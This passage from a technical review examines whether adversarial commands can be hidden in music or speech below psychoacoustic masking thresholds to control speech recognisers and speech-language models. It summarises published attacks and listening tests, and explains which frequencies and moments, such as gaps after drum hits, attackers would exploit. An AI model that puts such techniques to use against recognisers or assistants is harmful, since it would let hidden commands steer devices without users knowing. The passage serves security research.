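A component of size R then needs log₂(2 · round(R/Δ_i) + 1) bits. A component smaller than half a step rounds to zero and needs none. The perceptual entropy, in bits per sample, is the total bits for all components divided by the number of samples.

Johnston measured the perceptual entropy of 64-millisecond stretches of music, ranging from baroque harpsichord to heavy metal, with a bandwidth of 15 kHz. Only 1.8% of them exceeded 2 bits per sample, and none exceeded 2.23. For telephone speech, Johnston (1988), in *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria*, reports a mean of 1.4 bits per sample and a peak of 2.1. Painter and Spanias give about 2.1 for CD-quality music, which a compact disc stores at 16 bits per sample.

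Fewer than 14 bits per sample are free for hiding things, because most music is predictable and so holds less detail than 16 bits per sample suggests. Painter and Spanias mention 10 bits per sample as an example of what lossless compression needs. Subtracting the 2 audible bits measured by perceptual entropy leaves about 8, or 350,000 bits per second for one channel of a compact disc. This is a rough estimate, though data-hiding systems have come fairly close to it.

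A song with high perceptual entropy can still have plenty of room for inaudible sound. Rock scored high in Johnston's measurements, while piano and flute scored low. Rock has audible detail in nearly every frequency band, but it is also noisy enough to have a high masking threshold in nearly every band.

### The "13dB Miracle"

In October 1993, visitors to an Audio Engineering Society convention in New York heard three versions of a short piece of music. *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios* reports that the first was clean and the other two had a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 dB. In one, the noise was equally strong at all frequencies and constant in level, and the music sounded "grossly distorted". In the other, the noise followed the music from moment to moment and stayed below the masking threshold, and Harley found it "virtually inaudible".

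Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the example to Johnston, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Karlheinz Brandenburg, and has put the sounds online. It was a demonstration with one piece of music, not a controlled test. Still, at 13.6 dB below the music, the noise had about 4% of the music's energy, which is a lot to go unheard. CommanderSong added roughly the same amount in the louder of its files for direct input to Kaldi, and some listeners noticed it.

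A ratio of 13.6 dB looks reasonable under Johnston's formula, because ordinary music is a mixture of noise and tones. If the shaped noise stays the same distance below the music in every band, the lowest music-to-noise ratio at which it is inaudible is 5.5 dB for music that is all noise and about 15 to 40 dB for pure tones, depending on frequency.

Johnston's own listening test was more careful, and it shows how much the spectral shape of the noise matters. In a sound booth, 43 people on good headphones heard pairs of two-second clips, one original and one compressed to 4 bits per sample, and tried to pick the original. They chose correctly 47% of the time, no better than guessing. As a check, Johnston had added random noise to some organ clips, about 60 dB below the music, and listeners picked the clean version 87% of the time. A pipe organ is strongly tonal, so the unshaped noise presumably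 fell into parts of the spectrum where the organ had little sound to mask it.

### How much data fits

Watermarking systems hide data in recordings, for example to mark who owns them, and they show how much of a song's capacity for inaudible data is usable in practice. A four-word command such as "open the front door" needs very little of it. Schönherr and colleagues attacked a recogniser with a dictionary of more than 100,000 words. Picking one of 100,000 words takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so four words take about 66 bits. Grammar would lower this total.

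The highest rates of hidden data come from uncompressed files that nobody alters afterwards. Pinel, Girin and Baras (2010) reached about 250,000 bits per second per channel, depending on the music. Pinel and Girin (2011), in *A High-Rate Data Hiding Technique for Audio Signals based on INTMDCT Quantization*, raised this to 300,000, using a psychoacoustic model to decide how much each frequency component could change. *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) uses a cruder method that overwrites the last one, two or four bits of each sample.

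Data rates drop sharply when the hidden data has to survive processing. *Protecting Your Voice* (2025) hides up to 500 bits per second in speech and singing, but both sound quality and accuracy fall above 600. *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* (2024) compares systems at only about 30 bits per second, and its own system gets about one bit in a thousand wrong after added noise or coarser rounding. Computerworld reported on a system that sends data to a phone's microphone through music played on a loudspeaker. It reached up to 400 bits per second in ideal conditions and worked best with loud pop that had many dominant notes.

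| System | Bits per second | Time needed for 66 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pinel and Girin, per channel | up to 300,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* | 16,000–64,000 | 1–4 milliseconds |
| *Protecting Your Voice* | up to 500 | 0.13 seconds |
| Loudspeaker to phone (Computerworld) | up to 400 | 0.17 seconds |
| *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* | 32 | 2 seconds |

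Some watermarks described as inaudible do not fit within a masking budget. Overwriting the last bits ignores masking. *SilentCipher* (2024) cites masking as its inspiration, but it only requires the watermark to be no stronger than the recording at each frequency, which is a looser limit than any of the gaps in Johnston's formula. It also sets the watermark's phase opposite to the recording's, so the watermark makes each frequency component quieter and, at the maximum allowed strength, would cancel it completely.

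### Why spare capacity doesn't make a recogniser obey

Even the slowest of these systems could carry a short command in about two seconds, so a three-minute song has room for dozens. This capacity is little evidence that a recogniser would follow any of them. A watermark's designer also builds the decoder, and so can decide in advance that some tiny pattern stands for a 1. But an attacker has to work with a recogniser that someone else trained to transcribe speech.

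Capacity measures how many distinguishable perturbations fit in B(x). A large capacity doesn't guarantee that B(x) contains a δ for which F(x + δ) is the attacker's command. A recogniser that perfectly removed everything below the masking threshold before transcribing would give the same output for every perturbation in B(x), even if the song could carry 300,000 bits per second to a watermark decoder.

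Schönherr and colleagues measured something closer to a recogniser's own capacity. They varied how many phonemes per second they tried to hide in spoken recordings, testing 200 altered recordings at each rate. Word error rates rose clearly with the phoneme rate, but going below four per second brought no significant improvement. English has around 40 phonemes, so each carries at most 5.3 bits, and four per second comes to about 21 bits per second. At that rate, "open the front door", with about 14 phonemes, takes three and a half seconds. The perturbations were allowed to exceed the masking thresholds by 20 dB, so they were not confined to the budget.

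### What the recogniser registers between loud notes

A recogniser can respond to sound below the masking threshold because its input features don't account for masking. Schönherr and colleagues describe Kaldi's features as the logarithm of the energy at each frequency in each frame. The calculation discards phase but keeps the level at every frequency, even where a louder sound nearby would mask it for a human listener.

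In the earlier example of a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, model 1 puts the threshold at 44.6 dB one Bark higher, at 1,160 Hz. An added sound at 44 dB is below that threshold, so the model predicts that nobody will hear it. If the song itself has only 30 dB there, in the gap between two loud partials (the separate frequencies that make up a musical note), the added sound has 25 times the song's energy at that frequency. It raises the total to 44.2 dB and the recogniser's log energy by about 14 dB, with a range of 12 to 16 dB depending on phase.

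The same 44 dB sound added at 1 kHz, on top of the tone, would change the log energy by about 0.01 dB. The derivative of the logarithm explains the difference. For a log energy χ = log |X|², it is

dχ / d|X|² = 1 / |X|²

so a small amount of added energy has 10,000 times as much effect where the song is at 30 dB as where it is at 70 dB. An attacker's search follows this derivative and is drawn towards quiet parts of the spectrum. Some of them are masked gaps. Others are real silences, where the added sound would be audible.

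If the added sound goes right up to the threshold θ and its phase is unrelated to the song's, the log energy rises by

10 log₁₀ [1 + 10^((θ − X)/10)]

where X is the song's own level at that frequency. With the thresholds from the 70 dB tone, and 30 dB of music at each of the other frequencies, this gives:

| Frequency | Song | Threshold | Rise in log energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 30 dB | 27.6 dB | 2.0 dB |
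| 1,000 Hz | 70 dB | 61.6 dB | 0.6 dB |
| 1,160 Hz | 30 dB | 44.6 dB | 14.7 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 30 dB | 38.1 dB | 8.7 dB |

A tone can mask by far the most added energy at its own frequency, but energy added there affects the recogniser least. The frequencies just above a loud partial are the most useful to an attacker, because masking spreads upwards.

This complicates the case for dense music. In a passage of pure noise, with the threshold 5.5 dB below the music everywhere, a perturbation that fills the budget raises each log energy by only 1.1 dB. If the attacker also controls the phase, the change can range from a 6.6 dB fall to a 3.7 dB rise, though masking models predict such aligned additions poorly. An attacker can therefore make modest changes everywhere in noisy music, but large changes in a few places in music with separate loud notes. E_max and the signal-to-noise ratio measure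 total energy, so they don't distinguish between the two.

### What current front ends keep

Most modern recognisers pool energies into bands that widen with frequency, much as critical bands do. This approximates the ear's frequency resolution but not masking, because energy in one band doesn't raise a threshold in its neighbours. Pooling does weaken the effect in the example when one band covers both the loud partial and the gap. A recogniser with 80 bands typically has them about 40 or 50 Hz apart near 1 kHz, which is narrow enough to separate 1,000 from 1,160 Hz. Around 5 kHz they are about 200 Hz apart, and the gaps between a singer's harmonics largely disappear.

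OpenAI's open-source recogniser Whisper, whose encoder some audio-language models reuse, sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest log energy in its 30-second window and raises any lower value in its features to that floor. This discards some very faint sound, but if the loudest value is 96 dB, the floor is at 16 dB, well below both the 30 dB of music and the 44 dB addition. The floor is also the same at every frequency and throughout the window, whereas a masking threshold rises and falls with the music.

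Other audio-language models take their input from a neural codec, a network that replaces each short stretch of sound with a few entries from a learned codebook. Because this substitution is coarse, a faint perturbation may not change which entries the codec picks. But what the codec loses depends on its training, and designers commonly train codecs to reproduce spectra on a logarithmic scale. A 14 dB change is a large error on that scale, so this training pushes the codec to preserve the change even when listeners wouldn't notice its loss. The amount of masked sound that survives probably varies a good deal between codecs, particularly at the lowest bit rates.

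This shows only that masked sound reaches a trained network, not that the network relies on it. But ordinary training does nothing to make the network ignore masked sound, and experiments that remove inaudible sound before recognition suggest that networks do use it.

### What a drum hit adds

MPEG's models leave out forward masking, so B(x) is too small just after a drum hit. The shortfall can be estimated, at least roughly.

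Suppose the threshold is 60 dB during the hit and then falls steadily to 20 dB over 200 milliseconds, a recovery time within the 50 to 300 milliseconds found in experiments. As much energy fits under this slope as in 22 milliseconds at 60 dB, which is slightly less than one 25-millisecond recogniser frame. If the hit lasts 100 milliseconds, forward masking adds about 22% to the energy budget, or 0.9 dB. A recovery time of 50 milliseconds would add 0.2 dB, and one of 300 milliseconds would add 1.2 dB. Real forward masking falls fastest at the start, so these figures are probably too high.

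The effect on log energies is much larger. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, 18 complete frames fit into the 200 milliseconds after the hit. If the rest of the song is no louder than 20 dB at that frequency, an inaudible perturbation could raise the log energy in these frames by about 20 dB on average. If the recovery time is 50 milliseconds, only three fit. Frames that overlap the hit are of little use to the attacker, because the drum's energy in them is much greater than any the attacker can add.

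Masking before the drum hit hardly helps an attacker. It lasts 1 or 2 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a frame, so any frame that includes it also contains the drum or consists mostly of unmasked sound.

CommanderSong estimates that a recogniser needs three or four frames to identify a phoneme, so 18 frames could hold between four and six phonemes. Schönherr and colleagues got their best results at four phonemes per second, or 250 milliseconds each, so 200 milliseconds isn't quite enough for one. A command would have to stretch across several beats, and there is a gap after each drum hit only if the other instruments are quiet then. In a dense mix, guitars and cymbals already keep the masking threshold high between drum hits, so forward masking adds little.

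## Can a working command be kept below the masking threshold?

To test whether a command can work while staying below a recording's masking threshold, researchers build the threshold into the attacker's search, feed the resulting file directly into the recogniser and read the transcript. If the command appears in the transcript and the perturbation is below the threshold everywhere, such a command exists for that recording. A failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one.

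Most of the experiments on recognisers date from 2018 to 2023 and attacked systems that are now old. Every experiment that planted a command gave the attacker white-box access to the recogniser.

### Slack above the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues attacked a version of Kaldi trained on about 80 hours of people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. For every frame and frequency line, their search computes how many decibels the perturbation is below the threshold, which is the noise-to-mask ratio with its sign reversed. It adds a slack, λ, to each value, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each step by these numbers, so the perturbation changes most where it is far below the threshold, and should stop growing once it is λ decibels above it. With a slack of 20 dB, the perturbation can have 100 times as much energy as it would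 at the threshold. Another multiplier, fixed at the start, makes the changes larger where the threshold is high.

The researchers hid one text in 72 speech recordings and 70 pieces of music. After 500 steps, the results were:

| Slack | Word error rate, speech | Word error rate, music | Average excess over threshold, speech | Average excess over threshold, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.14% | 1.04% | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
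| 50 dB | 6.96% | 8.16% | 6.67 dB | 3.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 13.89% | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 22.74% | 5.88 dB | 3.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 31.77% | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 60.07% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 77.08% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

With no masking threshold applied, Kaldi got nearly every word of the command right. When the added sound could exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB, Kaldi got about a third of the words wrong, which would be one or two words in a four-word command. When the sound could not exceed the threshold at all, the attack mostly failed.

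The error rate on speech exceeds 100% because Kaldi often inserted words from the original speech. Music contains fewer words for it to insert, so the lower error rate for music at zero slack doesn't show that music hid the command better. The average also doesn't show whether Kaldi recognized the whole command in a few pieces of music or only a word or two of it in many.

Some of the errors came from the search rather than the threshold. When the researchers spread the command evenly over a speech recording, with 20 dB of slack, the error rate was 64.29% and the average excess was 7.04 dB. These fell to 36.43% and 5.49 dB when they used one of Kaldi's tools to find the timing that best suited the sounds already in the recording. With zero slack, the attack still failed even with better timing.

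The attack looks much more effective in another of their tests. They paired recordings at random with 120 different texts, leaving out any pair that needed more than six phonemes per second. They ran the search for up to 5,000 steps, checked the transcript every 100 steps, and stopped once it matched the command exactly. On music at zero slack, 91 of 100 attempts succeeded. On speech at 40 dB of slack, 98 of 100 did, which seems to be the source of the "up to 98%" success rate in the paper's abstract.

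At the same slack, 91% of attempts succeed even though the average error rate is 77%. Longer searches probably explain only part of this, since going from 500 to 1,000 steps left the average on music almost unchanged, at 77.60%. The stopping rule may matter more. A transcript can alternate between right and nearly right as the search continues, so 50 checks give it 50 chances to be right, while each average comes from one check at a fixed step. Leaving out the pairs with the most phonemes per second also made the task easier.

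### Why zero slack still left an excess

Even at zero slack, the perturbations in music exceeded the threshold by an average of 2.02 dB after 500 steps and 2.30 dB after 1,000. The multipliers shrink each step but don't cap the total perturbation, so a small step can push a frequency line from just below the threshold to above it. The line's multiplier is then zero, so later steps can neither raise nor lower it.

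Each step of the search can also add a little sound where the threshold leaves no room for it, and longer searches add more. The search scales the steps separately for each frequency line in each frame, but it has to apply them to a single waveform that overlapping frames share. As Schönherr and colleagues note, a change at one frequency also affects its neighbours. The 91 successes therefore don't show that 91 commands fit below the masking threshold, because the extra steps that produced some of them may also have pushed them further over it.

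The average can also hide much larger excesses at some frequencies, because an average of 2 dB could mean 2 dB everywhere or 20 dB in a tenth of the frequency lines and none in the rest.

A stricter setting didn't guarantee a quieter perturbation. Among successful files, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 21.76 dB with 20 dB of slack and 19.38 dB with none, so the zero-slack perturbations had about 70% more energy relative to the recording. Schönherr and colleagues explain that the attack takes more steps when the slack is small, and each step adds noise. They advise attackers to raise the slack instead of searching for longer.

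### Penalties for exceeding the threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* relies instead on the penalty described earlier, the average excess over the threshold. Its search tries to minimise

recogniser's error on the command + α × penalty

where α sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers found this hard to do from scratch. They therefore began with a small perturbation that produced the command, ignoring masking, and then reshaped it to reduce the penalty. Every 20 steps, the search raises α if the command works. Every 50 steps, it lowers α if the command doesn't work.

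The attack targeted Lingvo, an end-to-end speech recogniser from Google, and used 1,000 audiobook clips as carriers. Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentence perfectly for all 1,000 altered clips, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips perfectly.

The 100% success rate counts transcripts, and a transcript can be perfect whether or not the perturbation is below the threshold. To see why a penalty doesn't ensure that it is, let C(e) be the lowest recogniser error that the search can reach with an average excess of e. The search minimises C(e) + αe. If C falls smoothly, and ever more slowly, as the excess grows, the best excess is zero only when

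α ≥ −C′(0)

To keep the excess at zero, the penalty for the first bit of excess must be at least as large as the improvement it produces. If α is smaller, the search ends at a positive excess where −C′(e) = α. Nobody knows in advance how large α must be, and this attack lowers α whenever the command stops working. If a command can't be made to fit below the threshold, the search therefore produces a working command that exceeds it.

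If the perturbation exceeds the threshold by 20 dB in 10 of the 1,025 frequency lines in every frame, the average excess is about 0.2 dB. At the stated starting value of α, 0.05, the penalty adds only 0.01 to the total, about the same increase as if the probability Lingvo assigns to the command fell from 100% to 99%. The final excess may be much smaller, since α rises while the command keeps working, and some clips may have ended with none. But listeners could still tell the altered clips from the originals slightly more often than chance, so either some excess remained or the computed threshold was too high.

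Four years later, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* applied a masking penalty from the first step, without a separate stage for finding a small perturbation. It attacked a recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, using 50 audiobook clips and four target sentences. The attack succeeded for 95.5% of the combinations of clip and sentence. A comparison attack that ignored masking and penalised the perturbation's overall size succeeded for 94.5%. "Please open the door" worked in every clip, and the hardest sentence worked in 86%.

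The penalty did not lower the attacker's success rate, partly because the search starts with α low enough to find a working command in almost any clip and never goes below that value. The search then tries to find the highest α at which the command still works.

These perturbations were also large. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 7.06 dB with the masking penalty and 22.74 dB without it, so the perturbation had about 20% of the speech's energy instead of 0.5%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in this ratio, but its table of results shows the opposite. A 20% share is several times the 4–7% that Johnston's formula gives for telephone speech near 1 kHz. The MPEG model used in the attack is more lenient than Johnston's, so the perturbations may have been below its threshold. Even so, listeners judged only 36% of the clips clean, compared with 82% of the originals.

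Penalties also differ in how they add up the excess over the masking threshold. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) squares the excess at each point and takes the square root of the sum, so 20 dB in a single frequency line counts as 20, while 1 dB in each of 20 lines counts as about 4.5. A plain average treats the two alike, although the single spike is probably easier to hear. The new measure discourages spikes, but it is a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the search can still trade some excess for a better transcript.

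### Two different results for music

The Lingvo and SpeechBrain experiments used speech as the carrier. For music, the main comparison with the 2018 results comes from *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), which used an undefended Kaldi as the baseline for a defence. *Dompteur* ran the 2018 attack with and without its masking limits, for up to 2,000 steps, and counted only exact transcripts as successes.

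| Carrier | Commands that worked without masking limits | Commands that worked with masking limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Birdsong | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Music | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Chance can't explain the gap between 3 successes in 50 and 91 in 100. A different slack can't explain it either, because the 91 successes already came from a slack of zero. The lower cap on steps may have prevented a few successes, but according to the 2018 paper, zero slack typically requires 500 or 1,000 steps, well under the cap of 2,000.

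The choice of text is a more likely cause, because some texts probably suit some recordings far better than others. Eisenhofer and colleagues used a single command, "send secret financial report", while the 91 successes came from random pairings of music and text. When the 2018 experiments also used a single text for every recording, the error rate on music was 77%, much closer to the 2021 result.

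The music may also have differed. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention that their music samples had a wide range of loudness. The attack measures levels relative to the loudest point in a recording, so in quiet passages the threshold is low and the multipliers make the steps small. One quiet bar in the middle of a command could make the command fail.

The 2018 results are weak evidence that music would do worse than speech in longer searches. With 20 dB of slack, doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 cut the error rate on speech from 36.43% to 22.32%, but on music only from 31.77% to 31.60%. A clear advantage for speech by 2,000 steps would not be surprising. A possible reason is that a recogniser detects commands at the frequencies of the human voice, where recorded speech has plenty of energy to mask an addition and music may have much less.

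None of this fully reconciles the two studies, and the low count from 2021 doesn't measure what share of songs can carry a command. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried four step sizes. On speech, each one alone produced between 16 and 28 working commands, but taking the best result for each recording gave 37. So in many cases where a single step size failed, a working command existed and the search missed it. Trying more step sizes might have produced more.

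A success rate of 3 in 50 may be enough for an attacker who can choose the song, since they could try 50 and release one that works. An attacker who has to use a particular song will probably fail. The added sound was also quieter relative to the music in the successful pieces. Their signal-to-noise ratio, measured over short segments and then averaged, was 28.06 dB, compared with 23.26 dB for the pieces that succeeded without masking limits.

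### Changing only what the threshold hides

An attacker can also directly alter the parts of a recording that listeners supposedly can't hear. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) find the maskers in each frame and leave them unchanged, then either raise all the components below the masking threshold to that threshold or delete them. One version keeps the original phase, so the amount it adds to any component is less than the threshold. The method needs no knowledge of the recogniser, because it doesn't aim for any particular output.

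They tested it on two open-source recognisers, DeepSpeech and Sphinx, and on Google's speech service. On short recordings from volunteers, it produced these word error rates:

| Recogniser | Masked components raised to the threshold | Masked components deleted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 44% | 44% |
| Sphinx | 47% | 50% |
| Google | 40% | 38% |

These recognisers evidently relied on parts of the sound that a masking model classifies as inaudible. This supports the earlier argument based on log energies. The deletions are especially strong evidence because they add nothing to the recording.

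The altered recordings scored only 3.1 to 3.2 on PESQ, a software measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so the changes may have been audible. Garbling a transcript is also much easier than planting a command. Wu and Rajan count an attack as successful if even one word changes, which happened in at least 80% of the recordings for each recogniser.

### A hard limit

The most direct way to enforce a threshold is to cut the perturbation back after every step of the search. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, though their targets were speech denoisers, models that remove background noise from a voice recording. Their search lowers every frequency component of the perturbation that is above the limit to the limit, without changing its phase.

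One attack set its limit 12 dB below the masking threshold, so the perturbation has at most about 6% of the energy the threshold allows, because listeners could detect earlier attacks based on masking. It also included masking before and after loud sounds, which most attacks leave out, and used whichever threshold was higher at each point. Because the frames overlap, the rebuilt waveform can differ slightly from the trimmed components, but the 12 dB margin should absorb most of the difference.

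Under this limit, the attack could make all four denoisers turn clear speech into gibberish, even with almost no background noise in the recording. Numerical instability in the calculation that guides the search partly protected one of them. These results are good evidence that a neural network can react strongly to sound well below the masking threshold.

Attacks meant to make the denoiser output a chosen sentence were less successful. Some scored well on software measures of intelligibility, but the output didn't sound like the target sentence. The search maximised one of these measures, so it may have raised the score without producing the words. A recogniser may still be vulnerable, because it only has to output a few words of text, whereas a denoiser has to output several seconds of convincing speech.

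In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) attacked similar models using the slack from 2018. They tried to replace one person's speech with another's in 100 pairs of recordings, and measured success by transcribing the output with several versions of Whisper. For a model that rescales each frequency component of its input, the word error rate against the attacker's text was 23% with either 40 or 20 dB of slack, and 134% with none. Another model, which builds its output gradually from random noise, was harder to control, with an error rate of 71% even with 40 dB of slack.

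The collapse at zero slack looks much like the one in Kaldi seven years earlier. It may come from the method as much as from the threshold, since the multipliers again restrict the steps but don't remove any excess. The perturbation was larger at zero slack than at 20 dB, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8.53 dB compared with 12.90 dB.

### Whisper and audio-language models

That experiment used Whisper only to transcribe the results and did not attack it. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a hidden command against Whisper or an audio-language model under a strict masking threshold, though one may exist.

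The older results can't simply replace such a test. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, compared with Kaldi's 80, and it uses the surrounding words to resolve unclear sounds. Xie and colleagues took perturbations that garbled Wav2Vec 2.0's transcripts and fed them to a small version of Whisper. Wav2Vec 2.0 is a recogniser from 2020. Whisper's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. But they had designed the perturbations for other models, so the result shows that the attack didn't transfer and doesn't establish what a white-box attacker could do. Their attack also didn't use a masking threshold.

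Attacks built for newer models often use limits that have little to do with masking. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) plays a short burst of noise before the user's recording to control language models that accept speech. It caps the amplitude of each sample in the burst, at 0.02 in one experiment, and describes the result as effectively undetectable. If samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual, that cap is 34 dB below full scale. If a full-scale tone plays at 90 dB SPL, the burst could reach about 56 dB SPL. No speech is playing yet to mask it, and the threshold in quiet is only about 3 dB SPL at 1 kHz.

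### Strict, relaxed and penalised thresholds

In 2018, a white-box attacker could often plant a command in audio transcribed by Kaldi if the perturbation was allowed to exceed the masking threshold by 20 dB or more. But a limit that high is only loosely related to what people can't hear. Attacks that penalized perturbations for exceeding the threshold did better, with success rates of at least 95% against Lingvo in 2019 and SpeechBrain in 2023. However, those results were only for commands hidden in speech, and a success rate doesn't show how far each perturbation exceeded the threshold.

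None of these experiments shows that a song can carry a working command without exceeding the masking threshold anywhere. Sound below the threshold can garble the output of recognisers and denoisers, but the closest anyone came to keeping a planted command below it was with Kaldi at zero slack, where the average excess on music was about 2 dB. To show that it is possible, researchers would need to report the highest noise-to-mask ratio across every frame and frequency line of each successful file, along with the masking model and playback level they assumed. One song with a highest ratio at or below 0 dB would be enough.

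## Do people notice, on headphones and in a room?

Listening tests can check a masking threshold's predictions, but the results depend heavily on whether people hear the altered recording alone or can compare it with the original.

### One clip, or two side by side

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. The researchers had hidden sentences in 100 audiobook clips, making one version of each clip with the masking penalty and another with a 2018 attack that ignores masking. Each person took one of three tests, answered 20 questions and could replay the clips.

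In the simplest test, people heard a single clip and said whether it had any background noise. A second group heard a clip and its altered version, knowing that one had been altered, and chose the more natural one. A third group said whether two clips were identical.

Four years later, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* put similar questions to 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers. The participants took the survey on their own phones and computers, and 64% used headphones. The clips again came from audiobooks.

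| | Unaltered clips | Altered, with masking | Altered, without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip (2019) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Did not call a single clip clean (2023) | 18% | 64% | 86% |
| Called a pair different (2019) | 15% | 24% | 76% |
| Called a pair different (2023) | 10% | 56% | 100% |
| Picked the original from a pair (2019) | 50% by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Picked the original from a pair (2023) | 50% by chance | 80% | 80% |

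The single-clip test is closest to a real attack, since victims don't normally have the original to compare. In 2019, the gap between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But if the researchers divided people and questions evenly, each percentage comes from about 170 answers, and the four-point gap has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The masked clips could have sounded noisy much more often than the originals without the test detecting it.

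People did better when they could compare clips, choosing the original correctly 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about a third of pairs. The true share may be higher, because people can hear a difference without knowing which clip is the original. In 2023, everyone heard a difference in the pairs made without masking, but they picked the wrong clip as the original a fifth of the time.

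Listeners in 2023 noticed far more in the masked clips than listeners in 2019 did, probably mainly because the perturbations were large, with about 20% of the energy of the speech. The study used only two clips of each kind, so each percentage comes from 50 answers about two recordings, and an unlucky choice of clip could have a big effect. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given some listeners a visual clue.

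Even so, the 2023 results are good evidence that a masking threshold captures something that the signal-to-noise ratio misses. Relative to the speech, the masked perturbations had on average about 37 times as much energy as those made without masking, yet people called the masked clips clean more often. When they ranked four altered versions of a clip by quality, with 1 the best, the masked version averaged 1.18 and the unmasked one 2.58.

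### Could listeners understand the command?

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproof chamber to type what they heard in 21 recordings of speech. The listeners could replay each recording as often as they liked. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the versions with hidden commands. Both rates are fairly high because the sentences came from financial news and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. The commands didn't make the speech harder to follow, and nobody understood any of them.

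Three of the recordings contained only the perturbation, without the carrier speech that normally covered it. Nobody recognised any speech in those either. This is stronger evidence that the commands were unintelligible than a test with the carrier playing, because nothing was covering the words. It doesn't show that the perturbation was inaudible.

The 2023 survey had similar results. Everyone who transcribed a clip got the original speech right, and only three people reported other words in the background. One of them correctly identified "please" from the command "please open the door", in a clip made without masking. Nobody made out any of the command in the clips made with masking.

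### Rating quality with MUSHRA

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) test, which engineers developed to compare codecs. A listener can switch between the labelled original and several unlabelled versions, and rates each unlabelled version from 0 ("bad") to 100 ("excellent"). One of these is the original again, called the hidden reference, and another is a deliberately poor version, called the anchor. These two fix the ends of the scale and show whether the listener can hear the differences under test.

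Codec tests normally use an anchor with everything above 3.5 kHz removed, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. For their anchor, Schönherr and colleagues instead used a recording with a command hidden without regard to masking. Their other altered versions had 0, 20 and 40 dB of slack. Thirty people rated nine sets of recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong.

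The researchers excluded three people under the usual MUSHRA rules. One rule excludes anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of sets, which here means at least two of the nine. Another excludes anyone who rates the anchor above 90 that often. These rules make sense for comparing codecs, where listeners who hear no difference add no information. But they remove the people who would fail to notice a hidden command, so a MUSHRA test can't estimate what share of the public would notice one.

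The music ratings appear only in a chart of their spread, with no averages. Listeners rated the anchor lowest for all three pieces, as they did in the other sets. The hidden reference got 100 in almost every set, and listeners usually rated it above the masked versions. Schönherr and colleagues mention only one set, birdsong, in which the masked versions often scored above 80 and close to the original. So masking made the music sound better, but probably not as good as the original.

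Listeners gave the hidden reference high ratings but usually rated the masked versions below 100, even though they could have given 100 to several versions if they all sounded the same. They must therefore have been able to tell at least some of the masked versions from the original.

The amount of slack made little difference to the scores. Across all nine sets, the zero-slack versions averaged slightly higher than the others, but only the difference between 0 and 40 dB was statistically significant. This fits the earlier finding that zero slack didn't produce the quietest perturbations.

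### Tests for small differences

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes the standards for these tests, recommends MUSHRA for intermediate audio quality and a stricter method, BS.1116, for small impairments. In BS.1116, the listener hears the labelled original and two unlabelled clips, one of which is also the original, and grades both unlabelled clips from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Someone who can't hear the impairment has to guess which clip is which, so their errors cancel out over many trials. MUSHRA is less sensitive, partly because a very poor anchor can make several good versions seem almost equally good.

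An ABX test checks whether a listener can tell two clips apart, not how good they sound. The listener hears the two clips, A and B, then a clip X that is a copy of one of them, and says which one it is. Someone who only guesses has less than a 4% chance of getting at least 12 out of 16 right, so a listener who does that well can almost certainly hear a difference. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the difference may be audible to someone else or on better equipment.

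Schwarzer and colleagues gave 15 audio and multimedia researchers an ABX test with 12 pairs of five-second speech clips. The perturbations came from the team's attacks on speech denoisers, but with a tighter limit, apparently 16 dB below the masking threshold instead of 12. The listeners were right 59% of the time.

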